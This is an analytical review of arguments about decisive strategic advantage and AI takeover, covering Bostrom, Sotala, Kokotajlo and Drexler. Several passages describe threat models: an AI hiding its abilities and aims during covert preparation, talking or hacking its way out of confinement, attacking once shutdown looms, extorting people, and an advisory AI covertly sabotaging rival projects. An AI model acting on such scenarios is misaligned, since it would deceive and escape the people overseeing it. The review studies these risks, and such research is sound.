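**Internal coordination.** Suppose that a hundred people are in a position to seize power, and sixty of them disenfranchise the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. If each majority kept betraying the minority, only two people would be left. Every member of the original group can foresee this, so each has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that was a single unified agent would not have this problem. The argument seems right about the incentive, but it must be incomplete, because juntas and revolutionary parties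 have often taken power and kept it without shrinking to two members. Oaths, shared beliefs and fear of outsiders help hold them together, and the next purge is risky for those who start it.

A nuclear war to establish world government in the late 1940s would have caused appalling human, moral and economic harm. With a much greater technological lead, the harm would be far smaller. Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm every other at the press of a button, without killing anyone or damaging anything, and another that persuades the populations of other countries to lay down their arms with extremely effective propaganda. If such a nation meant to set up a fair world government, he is not sure there would be a cogent moral objection.

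Unlike the others, this last reason applies to people as much as to machines. The nation with the button is run by people, and the button is a tool that does one thing. Better tools would make a takeover easier for any government, and good forecasting tools would also reduce its uncertainty about the result. But they would not change how much its leaders wanted, what they refused to do, or whether they trusted one another. So a government with superhuman tools would probably be more willing to use its advantage than the Truman administration was, and less willing than the AI that Bostrom describes. Bostrom concludes that a future "power with superintelligence" would be more likely to form a singleton, and that phrase covers governments too.

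### The six superpowers

In chapter 6, Bostrom considers what a superintelligence could do. He warns against picturing it as a very clever person with poor social skills, and lists six tasks that matter for gaining power. A system that is good enough at one of these tasks has the corresponding "superpower".

| Superpower | What the system does well | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming and other ways of improving minds | Greater intelligence for itself |
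| Strategising | Planning, forecasting and setting priorities | Distant goals, and victory over intelligent opponents |
| Social manipulation | Modelling and persuading people | Human helpers, release from confinement, influence over states |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Computing power, money, control of infrastructure and military robots |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies | Weapons, surveillance, space colonisation |
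| Economic productivity | Profitable intellectual work | Wealth to buy influence and equipment |

For at least three of the six superpowers, an agent has the superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of global civilisation. So no more than one agent can have a given superpower at any time, but one agent need not have all six. A company could in principle lead the world in technology research while a government led it in hacking, and an alliance of the two would then have both superpowers. Bostrom does not discuss this case.

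Bostrom leaves open whether a system with only some of the superpowers is feasible. He thinks building a machine with any of them is probably about as hard as building human-level general intelligence, but he can conceive of a specialised engineering AI that has the technology research superpower and no other skills. It might be very good at simulating molecules, and could invent weapons or computers from a user's general description. This is more plausible if mastering one field is enough to produce a technology that is useful for almost everything, and his example is molecular manufacturing.

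He objects that engineering may not be separable from everything else, because the system would have to understand what its user wanted, predict how a design would behave in the real world, deal with unexpected faults and find materials. These are good reasons to doubt that the AI could do all the work alone, but weaker reasons to doubt that engineers could do it with the AI's help, since engineers already interpret requests and fix faults.

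Bostrom also thinks that a system with only some of the superpowers might gain others. One that was superhuman at amplifying intelligence could improve itself until it had the rest. One that was superhuman at strategy could arrange for human programmers to work on it. He makes no such claim for hacking or economic productivity, though either could fund the research. The argument depends on the system trying to become more capable. A narrow tool would not try, but its owners might use it to build the next tool, and a government that was superhuman only at AI research would presumably soon use that research to gain other capabilities.

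Commenters on *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's post on this chapter, debated whether a narrow AI could be decisive. One feared an AI that could beat the world at finance or war, because it would operate within accepted institutions such as a hedge fund or an army until it was too late to stop. Its "master" could then gain control of much else. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets permanently before they let one trader own most of the world. The reply seems sound for finance, where winnings last only as long as other people honour them, but it would not work against an army, because the losing side can't cancel a war.

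The same post quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Bostrom likens the relation between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like that between an elephant and a mouse. If Davis is right, even an AI that outperformed people at everything might lack a decisive strategic advantage.

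### A takeover in four phases

Bostrom illustrates in four phases how an AI that wanted power, and had no peers, might get it. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a system that can improve itself, although people still do most of the work. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the system becomes better than the researchers at designing AI, and ends up with all six superpowers. In the covert preparation phase, it makes a robust long-term plan and hides its abilities and aims. If it is confined, it persuades someone to let it out or escapes by hacking, and then acquires money, computers and human helpers. In the overt implementation phase, it no longer needs secrecy, and may attack humanity directly or destroy people's habitat while it builds what it wants.

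He asks readers not to rely on the details, which are only illustrative, but one of them bears on whether people could do the same. He retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI designs proteins that assemble into simple molecular machines, orders the DNA from commercial laboratories, and finds a person willing to mix the contents of the vials. The simple machines then build better ones. Bostrom notes that only the protein design and the later engineering require superhuman ability. Persuading a gullible stranger takes ordinary skill, and the strategy is also merely human, since a person invented the scenario.

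On that account, a group of people with a sufficiently good molecular design tool could follow the same plan, without needing to fool anyone into helping them. But Yudkowsky's scenario has no opponent who notices and responds, and carrying it out would be much harder than describing it. Bostrom lists overcoming intelligent opposition as a use of only one superpower, strategising. The scenario therefore supports the idea that narrow tools could produce a decisive weapon, but it is little evidence of whether human planners could get that weapon built and deployed while rivals were trying to stop them.

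### What a wise singleton needs

The "wise-singleton sustainability threshold" in chapter 6 is the level of capability at which a patient singleton without opponents could go on to take over much of the accessible universe. Bostrom thinks the threshold is so low that a few narrow skills would be enough to reach it. Present-day humanity is well above it, and people with stone axes and fire may have been above it 20,000 years ago, even though they could not have formed a singleton.

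A patient singleton could postpone dangerous technologies, improve its education and collective decision-making first, and consider each step carefully. It would need very little technology to do this because it would have no enemies and no need to hurry.

The threshold is therefore more useful for thinking about the period after a takeover than about the takeover itself. Bostrom's argument suggests that if a group with a few superhuman tools had somehow removed all opposition, it could go on to achieve almost anything without general superintelligence. But the threshold applies only to a singleton that is already well coordinated internally. A group that had just conquered the world would still have to prevent revolts and keep its own members from turning on each other, which the threshold doesn't account for.

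### The operator of an oracle

In chapter 10 Bostrom considers kinds of superintelligence that might be easier to control. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. He argues that they differ less in their ultimate capabilities than in the safety precautions they allow. An oracle could explain step by step how to do what a genie would do, or write the source code for a genie. The oracle's main attraction is that people can keep it physically isolated.

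This precaution protects people from the machine but not from its owner. Bostrom observes that a genie gives enormous power to whoever controls it, and that "the same holds for an oracle". The rules for who may question an oracle, in what order, and who hears the answers could therefore matter a great deal. A sovereign, by contrast, might be designed to give no person or group special influence and to resist later attempts to corrupt it, so in this respect the most independent system could be the safest.

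A decisive strategic advantage gained through an oracle would belong fully to its human operator, who chooses the goal and carries out the plan. But an oracle is generally superintelligent, and it can supply the plan as well as the technology. So the case shows that a person could hold a decisive strategic advantage through a machine with no ambitions of its own, but not through a machine that was good at only one thing.

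Bostrom is sceptical of proposals to build "tool-AI", which would be as passive as ordinary software. He argues that special-purpose programs could not cover all the tasks in a modern economy, and that a very powerful search for solutions might start to behave like an agent. For example, it might produce a plan to find an answer by acquiring more computers and getting rid of anyone who could interrupt it. He thinks a program could come up with such a plan only if it had a model of the world about as rich as a normal adult's, although extra skill in some areas might make up for ignorance in others. The plan would include very difficult steps, such as inventing a weapon several generations ahead of existing ones.

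These requirements apply to a program that takes over by itself. People already understand the world as adults do, so a tool they used would need to supply only the difficult steps. Bostrom does not consider that division of labour in his discussion of tools, because his concern there is software that pursues an unintended solution. He does note that an oracle's user could cause a disaster by following its plan in good faith.

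### What the definition needs and what the prediction needs

The definition requires one holder only in the sense that some project must be able to use its advantages together. Bostrom clearly thinks a group can do this, since otherwise he would have no reason to worry about a hundred conspirators betraying each other. The prediction of an AI takeover requires stricter unity, because it relies on an AI whose parts have no interests of their own. An AI made up of many agents with separate goals might face the conspirators' problem too.

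The definition also doesn't require general competence; it refers to technology but not to intelligence. How much general competence a holder needs depends on the strength of the opposition and the quality of the technology. Bostrom's engineering AI would show that the superhuman abilities need not be general, if it could be built, but he doesn't know whether it could. In his takeover scenario, however, the AI has all six superpowers when the covert phase begins.

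Only the prediction of a takeover assumes a machine with plans and settled intentions. In Betz's reconstruction, that prediction requires the instrumental convergence thesis as well as the means to take control and the orthogonality thesis. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that systems with almost any goal are likely to want as many resources as possible, which would give a machine a motive to take over. The thesis is unnecessary for humans with a decisive strategic advantage, who may want power for familiar reasons or not want it at all.

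The book never works through a case in which people with only narrow tools face a competent opponent. The closest example is a nation that can disarm all others at the press of a button, but Bostrom assumes that the button works.

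## 2016 to 2019: a lower threshold, a slower lead and services without a single agent

In his book, Bostrom predicts a takeover by one superintelligence after a takeoff too fast for rivals to follow. Between 2016 and 2019, three writers took that prediction seriously but each revised a different part of it. Kaj Sotala, a researcher writing for the Foundational Research Institute, argued that an AI could do terrible harm without being able to dominate the world. Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a project could get a decisive lead even if the takeoff lasted years. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed, doubted that superhuman capability had to come as an agent.

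### Sotala: harm without domination

In a 2016 post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala responded to the common criticism that AI takeover stories require every event in a long chain to happen. Sotala argued that most of these events can come about in several ways, so blocking one way is not enough. If an AI could gain power by any of three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 66%.

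Sotala developed this into a chapter in 2018, which later appeared in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI* (2024). The chapter separates the claim that an AI could become able to do serious harm from the claim that its values might lead it to do so. Most earlier writers had stated the claim about ability in terms of a decisive strategic advantage. Sotala thinks the argument does not require that much. An AI that destroyed civilisation and perished in the process would have caused a catastrophe without having a decisive strategic advantage on Bostrom's definition, because it would never have dominated anything.

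Sotala therefore defines a "major strategic advantage" as "technological and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". By catastrophic risk he means one that could seriously damage human well-being across the world and kill ten million people or more. He adds that a disaster on this scale could weaken institutions and make it harder for governments to cooperate, so the results might be worse if a later AI project went wrong.

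The new threshold, the ability to kill ten million people, is lower, and any number of actors can meet it at once, whereas only one at a time can be in a position to dominate all the others. Sotala says that American and Russian nuclear weapons could probably kill most of humanity, and that the Soviet Union could once produce 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year. By his definition, both countries seem to have had a major strategic advantage for decades, although neither could dominate the other. The American arsenal of 1949 might not have qualified, since the Harmon committee expected the bombing itself to kill far fewer than ten million people.

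A major strategic advantage can't simply replace a decisive one, because it is a better measure of how much others should fear its holder than of what its holder can get. Sotala's partial answer is that an AI that could not take over might still use extortion, threatening limited damage to gain resources or influence events in its favour. He thinks this would be feasible if nobody could trace the AI, if it had allies who would protect it, or if it controlled an organisation that nobody could attack without enormous collateral damage. It might also work if stronger AIs were already causing trouble and this one seemed too minor to punish. These conditions are fairly demanding, and nuclear powers, which can make the same kind of threat, have found deterrence much easier than extortion.

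### When an AI would stop cooperating

Bostrom's AI hides its aims until it is strong enough to win. Sotala asks whether it would really wait, using a simple model by Carl Shulman. An AI with a probability *P* of success would rationally attack if

*P* × (value of success) + (1 − *P*) × (value of failure) > (value of continued cooperation).

For example, suppose the AI values a successful attack at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 30. It should attack once its chance of success exceeds 30%. If it then learns that its developers plan to shut it down, cooperation might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough, which makes the AI much more dangerous even though its abilities have not changed.

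Rivals have a similar effect. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage with enough preparation. The longer either waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each should act when its chances are best, even if they are slim. He describes a possible future in which many mediocre AIs revolt for this reason and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

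An AI's goals also limit its methods. Unlike a gun, a pandemic threatens everybody, and an AI that still needed human workers to keep the electricity on would hurt itself by killing them. Sotala suggests that an AI would have less reason to hold back if it could rebuild infrastructure or operated in a highly automated economy. The same reasoning applies to a human government, which depends even more on other people staying alive.

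Sotala thus keeps a modified version of the claim that the machine has a settled will. Its aims still conflict with ours and it still does its own planning, but whether it acts depends on its alternatives as well as its strength.

### One AI or a community of AIs

Sotala uses "individual takeoff" to mean a single AI becoming powerful enough to dominate humanity. He describes three ways this could happen, which can reinforce one another. In a hardware overhang, computers improve faster than software, so when someone finds the right algorithm, there is already enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of copies of the AI. In a speed explosion, an AI designs faster hardware, runs on it, and designs the next generation sooner. In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a qualitatively smarter successor, which does the same.

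His evidence for the overhang includes early work on teaching programs to play Atari games. The first well-known method, published in 2015, used graphics processors. A year later, another method got better results on an ordinary processor with less training time. The hardware needed for a new ability can therefore fall quickly, but this single case from a narrow field does not show that the first general AI would leave much hardware to spare.

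The overhang need not favour one AI. The takeoff would be individual if a single system filled the spare computers with its own copies, but if many separate systems shared them, it would be what Sotala calls a "collective takeoff". He takes the idea partly from the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall, who argued in 2008 that an AI would be foolish to improve itself alone, because the rest of the economy would be improving AI too. Hall thought the AI would do better to specialise in what it did best and buy everything else.

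Hall thought a rapid takeoff could still happen. AIs that think and communicate faster than humans would gain more by trading with one another than with humans, so their part of the economy would grow fastest. He suggested it might grow from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion within a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. Sotala concludes that the community of AIs could have a decisive strategic advantage even if no member did, because together they could do everything humanity can.

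The collective takeoff argument drops the claim that there must be one holder, but perhaps too easily. Trading partners do not have to act together. The world's private companies jointly own far more than any government, but this gives them no advantage over governments unless they can agree on how to use it. A community of AIs might find it easier to agree, since they could communicate quickly and might share an interest in being free of human control. The argument shows that they could have enough resources, but it does not explain why they would agree.

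Sotala also describes a gradual shift of power. Companies automate tasks to save money, the systems improve, and people hand them more responsibility until large parts of society depend on them. The systems could be simple and specialised at first. The shift could happen without anyone winning a contest, so it is hard to say when anyone would have gained an advantage.

### Crucial capabilities

Sotala challenges the claim that a takeover requires general competence. People worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have whatever abilities a takeover requires, and he argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. He calls them "crucial capabilities" and discusses three (biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation), though he expects there are others. He notes that even narrow AI could have them. Some critics say that intelligence has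 many dimensions, so no machine will exceed us in all of them. Sotala replies that a machine would only need to exceed us in the ones that matter for a takeover.

How much capability is enough depends on the defences. Skill in designing pathogens that would be disastrous today might be harmless in a world with excellent vaccines and surveillance. For this reason, Sotala's examples of existing harm vary in strength. The WannaCry malware of 2017 infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries and disrupted hospitals, and an attack on three substations in Ukraine cut power to about half the homes in a region of some 1.3 million people. Neither came close to killing ten million people. The smallpox programme is much better evidence of catastrophic capability, and it needed no AI. Sotala says that such weapons have not caused a catastrophe because of the values of the people who control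 them, and that causing one would not take superhuman ability.

The chapter presents crucial capabilities mostly as a route to a major advantage. The main exception is a scenario in the blog post in which Google relies on a strategy AI to plan its product launches. The AI is officially only an adviser, but it nudges the company into increasingly questionable steps and writes obscure code that detects and sabotages other people's AI projects, until Google is the world's dominant power. Sotala classes this as a decisive advantage gained through crucial capabilities by a single AI that is confined but effectively in control.

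People do much of the visible work in that scenario, using the money and reach of an existing company. If the executives wanted world power themselves, the story would barely change, and the AI would be a very good tool. But it would be a tool for strategy, which Bostrom listed as the ability that overcomes intelligent opposition. The scenario drops the requirement that the holder be superhuman at everything. It doesn't show that a company with a superhuman tool for another task, such as designing pathogens, could get as far with ordinary human planning.

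### Kokotajlo: why a slow takeoff could still produce a winner

Many people who expected a slow takeoff concluded that a decisive strategic advantage was unlikely because they did not expect any AI to leap suddenly ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* and described his case as an argument by analogy with history.

He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He observed that for much of history a 30-year technological lead was probably not enough to let a country take over the world, but that during and after the Industrial Revolution it plausibly was. He attributed the difference to the pace of change, because 30 years of fast progress contain many more inventions than 30 years of slow progress. If the necessary lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, it would be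 between 0.3 and 3 years in a soft takeoff.

Leads of that size are fairly common among companies today. If a company or country started the takeoff a year or two ahead and kept that lead, the lead might become decisive.

Kokotajlo also needed a reason to think that the leader would stay ahead, and he argued that it could hoard its ideas. In his model, projects discover ideas and choose whether to share them, and the more ideas a project can use, the faster it finds new ones. A leader that keeps its discoveries secret therefore pulls away. It gives up the money it could make by selling its inventions, but it might attract the best staff and investors and lobby for regulations that slow its competitors down.

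He also used this to explain why no country took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Spies and departing employees had decades to steal ideas that were spread across whole economies. In a soft takeoff, a single company could hold the important ideas, and there would be only a few months or years to steal them.

### What Kokotajlo took back

Kokotajlo soon found a serious mistake in the argument, and in January 2021 he explained it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

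Suppose a rival discovers 10 useful ideas a year. A leader with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the rival discovers 100 ideas a year and could match those 30 in under four months. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

On the same numbers, the lead that Kokotajlo thought sufficient in the industrial age, 30 years at 10 ideas a year, is also 300 ideas. So is the 3-year lead he thought sufficient after a tenfold speed-up, at 100 ideas a year. Measured in ideas, the faster pace does not lower the threshold. It seemed to because he assumed that the leader would stay three years ahead.

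Whether a lead lasts depends on where the leader's ideas come from. If every project uses only its own discoveries, the lead in time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Bostrom's model behaves the same way when recalcitrance stays constant, and under those conditions the original argument works.

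Kokotajlo also considers a leading project that makes only 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research. He compares the projects to racing cars and the public research to a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The leader gets slightly farther ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been during the twentieth century.

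When a reader said that the main claim had survived, Kokotajlo replied that the corrected argument supported nearly the opposite conclusion. He said that the more widely a takeoff is spread across the world, the more strongly leads tend to shrink automatically. He still believed that the necessary lead shortens as progress accelerates, and that leads of 0.3 to 3 years are common. He also thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30% figure, which appears to be a guess.

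One commenter on the review suggested that hoarding could become easier, because leaks and espionage depend on social processes, which might not speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help a leader but was unsure whether it would be enough. Another commenter distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in one important capability. Capabilities compete for the same money and people, so a project might get very far ahead in one field while falling behind in others.

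A holder with narrow tools would have a large advantage in a few areas. Kokotajlo's model can't show whether that would be decisive, because it counts ideas regardless of subject. Three hundred secret ideas about missile defence would count the same as three hundred about advertising.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Christiano, among others. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead technologically to win a war easily, but he did not expect this of a company. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He had in mind a company that used advanced technology to help it capture the American government through lobbying and activism, not one that went to war with the United States. Elsewhere he supported this possibility with the history of the conquistadors. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company.

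Kokotajlo's argument does not require the holder of the advantage to be a machine that plans, or to be set on using it. He gives the advantage to a "faction or entity", and says the holder might be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or might try and fail through bad luck. The argument would apply equally to a ministry full of people. It does need a single, fairly disciplined holder, because hoarding fails if members sell secrets or leave for a rival. A loose alliance of companies would probably be worse at hoarding than one company.

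### Drexler: superhuman services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI could become superhuman at nearly everything but rejects the assumption that a single agent would need to have all these abilities. He reasons from how people develop AI, which involves many separate tasks, such as proposing designs, running tests and fixing faults. If AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too. Each improvement then makes further improvements faster. This creates an accelerating cycle like the one Bostrom describes, but it improves AI technology as a whole, without any one system having to rewrite itself.

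This cycle produces what Drexler calls services, which are systems that perform a bounded task when someone wants it done. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can eventually cover any task, and Drexler calls it "comprehensive AI services". In the EA Global talk published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explains that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence", and that agents are useful products of such a technology base, which is not itself an agent.

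Drexler's main example is translation. A superb translator would need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, and could be superhuman in all of them. Its job would still be to turn one text into another and then stop. Nobody would gain by giving it preferences about the future of the world, and a developer who wanted it to be efficient would want it to use computing power only for translation. He also treats engineering design as a series of steps that different components perform and people check. None of these components has the task of improving itself.

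Drexler defines a service by the job it does, not by its internal design, so a single model with very broad knowledge can count as one if each task is bounded. His collection of services as a whole is fully general and includes strategic advice. He drops the claim that the holder must be a generally competent *agent* but keeps general competence, so he is not arguing that people could dominate the world with two or three superhuman tools.

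### Who holds the advantage if there is no agent?

Drexler does not claim that services would make a decisive strategic advantage impossible. If one group automated AI research first, it might pull far ahead of the group in second place. A large enough lead in economic production, technology, strategy, hacking or persuasion could be decisive.

Only one agent at a time can have a "superpower" in Bostrom's sense, so Drexler proposes the word "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by today's standards but that several parties might share. Superintelligence would certainly bring supercapabilities, but whether anyone got a superpower would depend on how the technology spread, which people can influence.

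The organisation that controlled the services would then hold the decisive advantage. Drexler notes that AI research in 2019 was spread over many groups, and that automation need not change this. But if progress became very steep and depended on private tools, one leader might gain most of the strong capabilities. He adds that governments could divide complementary capabilities between organisations, so that each needed the others. No single organisation would then hold a decisive advantage, although a coalition might.

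In Drexler's account, the danger comes mostly from people. He writes in his preface that what AI systems might choose to do looks like a relatively tractable problem, and that his approach highlights what humans might choose to do with their capabilities. Machines would supply the options, but their human owners would hold the lasting goals and make the final choice of plan.

He also hopes that no one will need to hold the advantage. Before dangerous agents appeared, people could use superhuman services to simulate every attack they could think of and design defences with a wide margin. They could then deploy security systems to detect and block physical threats. An agent that later wanted to take over would be superintelligent but have no superpowers, because its opponents would also be superintelligent and much better equipped.

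Someone has to run the security systems, however, and an organisation able to monitor and restrain every untrustworthy actor on Earth would have most of what Bostrom requires of a singleton. Drexler calls the services impartial and admits that they raise deep questions about constitutional order, which he doesn't try to settle. His plan also depends on a period in which the defenders can prepare without opposition. Two rival states would not get such a period if each suspected that the other's defences were a bid for control.

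### Would competition favour unified agents anyway?

The most serious objection to Drexler is that organisations relying on bounded services would lose to those that let a single agent run things. Sotala had already given two versions of it. In 2016 he pointed out that narrow AI often needs major changes or a complete redesign before it can do a new job. A system that could learn any job would be cheaper. As companies automated the easy tasks, the remaining bottlenecks would be tasks that required flexibility.

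Sotala adds in his chapter that almost any company might do better under a mind designed to run it, perhaps with similar minds in place of its employees. Such a mind could think faster, take in more information and pursue one purpose without office politics. Armed forces face similar pressure to automate. Sotala cites automatic missile defences that give their operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, and drones that enemies can disable by jamming the link to their human pilots.

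Drexler's service for developing new services answers the point about redesign, at least in principle, since automated development would make new specialised systems cheap to build. He accepts the military examples but limits what follows from them. He expects machines to take control of tactics, where speed matters, but strategy allows more time and the quality of decisions matters more. Drexler argues that an AI able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. A leader in a hurry can pick from a short list by instinct. Human choice is also compatible with a fast response, since American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades and it still provides for immediate retaliation.

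He also thinks that senior officials would keep their authority because giving it up would bring them more risk and little benefit. This seems plausible for presidents and generals, but less so for a company whose investors can replace the management, or for the weaker side in a war, which may accept a risk that the stronger side would refuse.

Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy is also less clear than his argument requires. In a fast war, a day of automated fighting could eliminate the options that leaders planned to choose from that evening. The chess results described earlier are also a reason to doubt that giving leaders time to think would be enough, because the players' problem was not a lack of time. Leaders do contribute something that chess players do not, since they decide what counts as winning.

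People could also keep the formal right to choose but stop using it. Sotala describes a company whose AI only gives advice but has never been wrong, so no manager will risk a job by going against it. Drexler answers part of this worry by proposing that advisers present the costs, benefits and risks of several options without trying to get any one accepted. Such an adviser would not manipulate its clients, but they might still follow it every time because that kept working. Outsiders would then find it very hard to tell whether the company or its adviser held the advantage.

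## 2020 to 2022: the dispute over whether narrow tools could be enough

Drexler's services would have covered every task, including strategic advice, so he left open whether people could win with a few superhuman tools and their own plans. Writers on AI risk argued about this between 2020 and 2022. Kokotajlo gave two reasons to think that modest advantages could have large effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to decide who ended up in control, and others responded to his argument.

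### Persuasion tools

In *Persuasion Tools*, which he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that changes what people believe. His examples included programs that test which messages work on which voters, feeds that select what people read, chatbots that argue for a position, and a "coach" that follows a conversation and suggests what to say next. Weak versions of most of these already existed. He thought they might become much stronger before anyone built general AI, because persuasion doesn't require general intelligence and a program can learn from millions of conversations with similar people.

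He imagined that ideological movements would be important users of the tools, both to win recruits and to keep their own members loyal. Large movements would have more money and data, so they would build better tools and grow further. He thought this would probably lead to fewer, more powerful ideologies, which would split less often because whoever ran the tools could standardise what members believed.

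The tools could matter without being very good. Kokotajlo mentioned a 10% improvement in how well a movement's messages spread. If one movement kept that edge over a rival through 25 rounds of sharing, the ratio of its messages to the rival's would grow almost elevenfold. In practice the rival would copy the tools, and Kokotajlo expected people's defences to improve too. He predicted a gradual and fairly small decline in public reasoning, and gave only a 5% chance that the problem was more important than making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

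Persuading a movement's own members bears most directly on who could hold a decisive strategic advantage. A coalition is weak because its members may betray one another, as Bostrom's hundred conspirators would. A narrow tool that made members sincerely loyal would reduce that weakness, and people could still do all the planning. A human group might then have some of the unity that Bostrom expected only an AI to have.

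The post's subtitle is the question "AI takeover without AGI or agency?" Kokotajlo later called this wording a mistake but defended the idea with a story. In it, some people jokingly program a persuasion tool to make its users want as many paperclips as possible, then test it on themselves. It works, and they keep using it to stay committed while they conquer everyone else. People do the fighting, research and planning, and the tool has no goals. Kokotajlo thought it fair to call this an unusual kind of AI takeover because an AI had given the conquerors inhuman aims. It seems clearer to say that the group holds the advantage, since nobody else is making decisions.

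One commenter replied that people promoting paperclips would lose to people with equally good tools and a more attractive cause, and Kokotajlo agreed. If so, the owner of persuasion tools could use them to strengthen causes that already appeal to people, but not to promote just anything. Another reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, which would make cooperation harder without putting anyone in charge. The post doesn't explain how a movement with devoted members would overcome an opposing army.

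There is now better evidence that AI can beat skilled human persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compared AI systems with debate champions and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes in the beliefs people report to researchers.

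This effect is much larger than the 10% and 30% improvements that Kokotajlo thought would already matter. However, giving money once is very different from obeying a movement for years, and outperforming human canvassers doesn't give an advantage over a rival with the same AI. The experiments make persuasion a good example of a superhuman ability in one area, but they don't show that it could be decisive.

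### The conquistadors

Kokotajlo's other argument, in *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), draws on three Spanish and Portuguese commanders who defeated much larger opponents between 1506 and the 1530s.

| Commander | European force | Target | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 men and 13 horses on landing | Aztec empire, several million people | Local enemies of the Aztecs joined him; smallpox arrived during the war |
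| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Civil war and plague had already weakened the Incas |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 men | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | Better ships, local allies, some reinforcements from Portugal |

In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. He argues against a simple model in which a new AI starts with almost no resources, so it would need godlike technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had no such technology. Their guns took about two minutes to reload, and they fought mostly with swords.

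Both Cortés and Pizarro captured an emperor and tried to rule through him. Kokotajlo doubted that their equipment alone explained their success. He thought that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his weapons and then left, they would probably not have conquered Mexico. He suggested that the Europeans also had better strategic and diplomatic judgement, gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés, whereas the Incas apparently knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

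The objection that the conquistadors relied on local allies is older than Kokotajlo's essay. In the 2014 comments on KatjaGrace's post, one reader cited the Spanish conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, and another replied that far more than a few hundred people had done the conquering. Local rebels had joined in large numbers, wrongly assuming that they would keep a favoured position afterwards. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo replied in the thread years later that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI on strategy.

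His reply shows that a small group can win without being stronger than everyone else, but it makes the conquests weaker examples of a decisive strategic advantage, because an army that is 98% allies can collapse if the allies go home. Commenters on the talk added that the native peoples were hostile to one another and sought allies for their own purposes, and that the Spanish afterwards ruled through local elites and existing systems of tribute. Cortés seems to have held a very strong position within a coalition, and he turned it into control only by breaking his treaties once the main enemy was gone.

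Other readers thought disease was the main cause. One argued that smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, which set off the civil war, and that it killed between 60% and 90% of the population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's victories and that it also killed Cortés's allies. He added that even if disease had removed 90% of the Americans' strength, a conqueror outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. The critic answered that a society that has just lost 90% of its people does not behave like a healthy society a tenth of the size, because its chain of command collapses. This seems right, though it applies much better to Peru than to Mexico.

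In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo then wrote down what he expected to find in a 1,400-page history of the two conquests, and scored his predictions after reading it. He concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease, and possibly more than 50%, since the Spanish had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before smallpox arrived. He ranked horses first among the technologies, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, though he thought the small ships Cortés built on the lake around the capital might belong higher.

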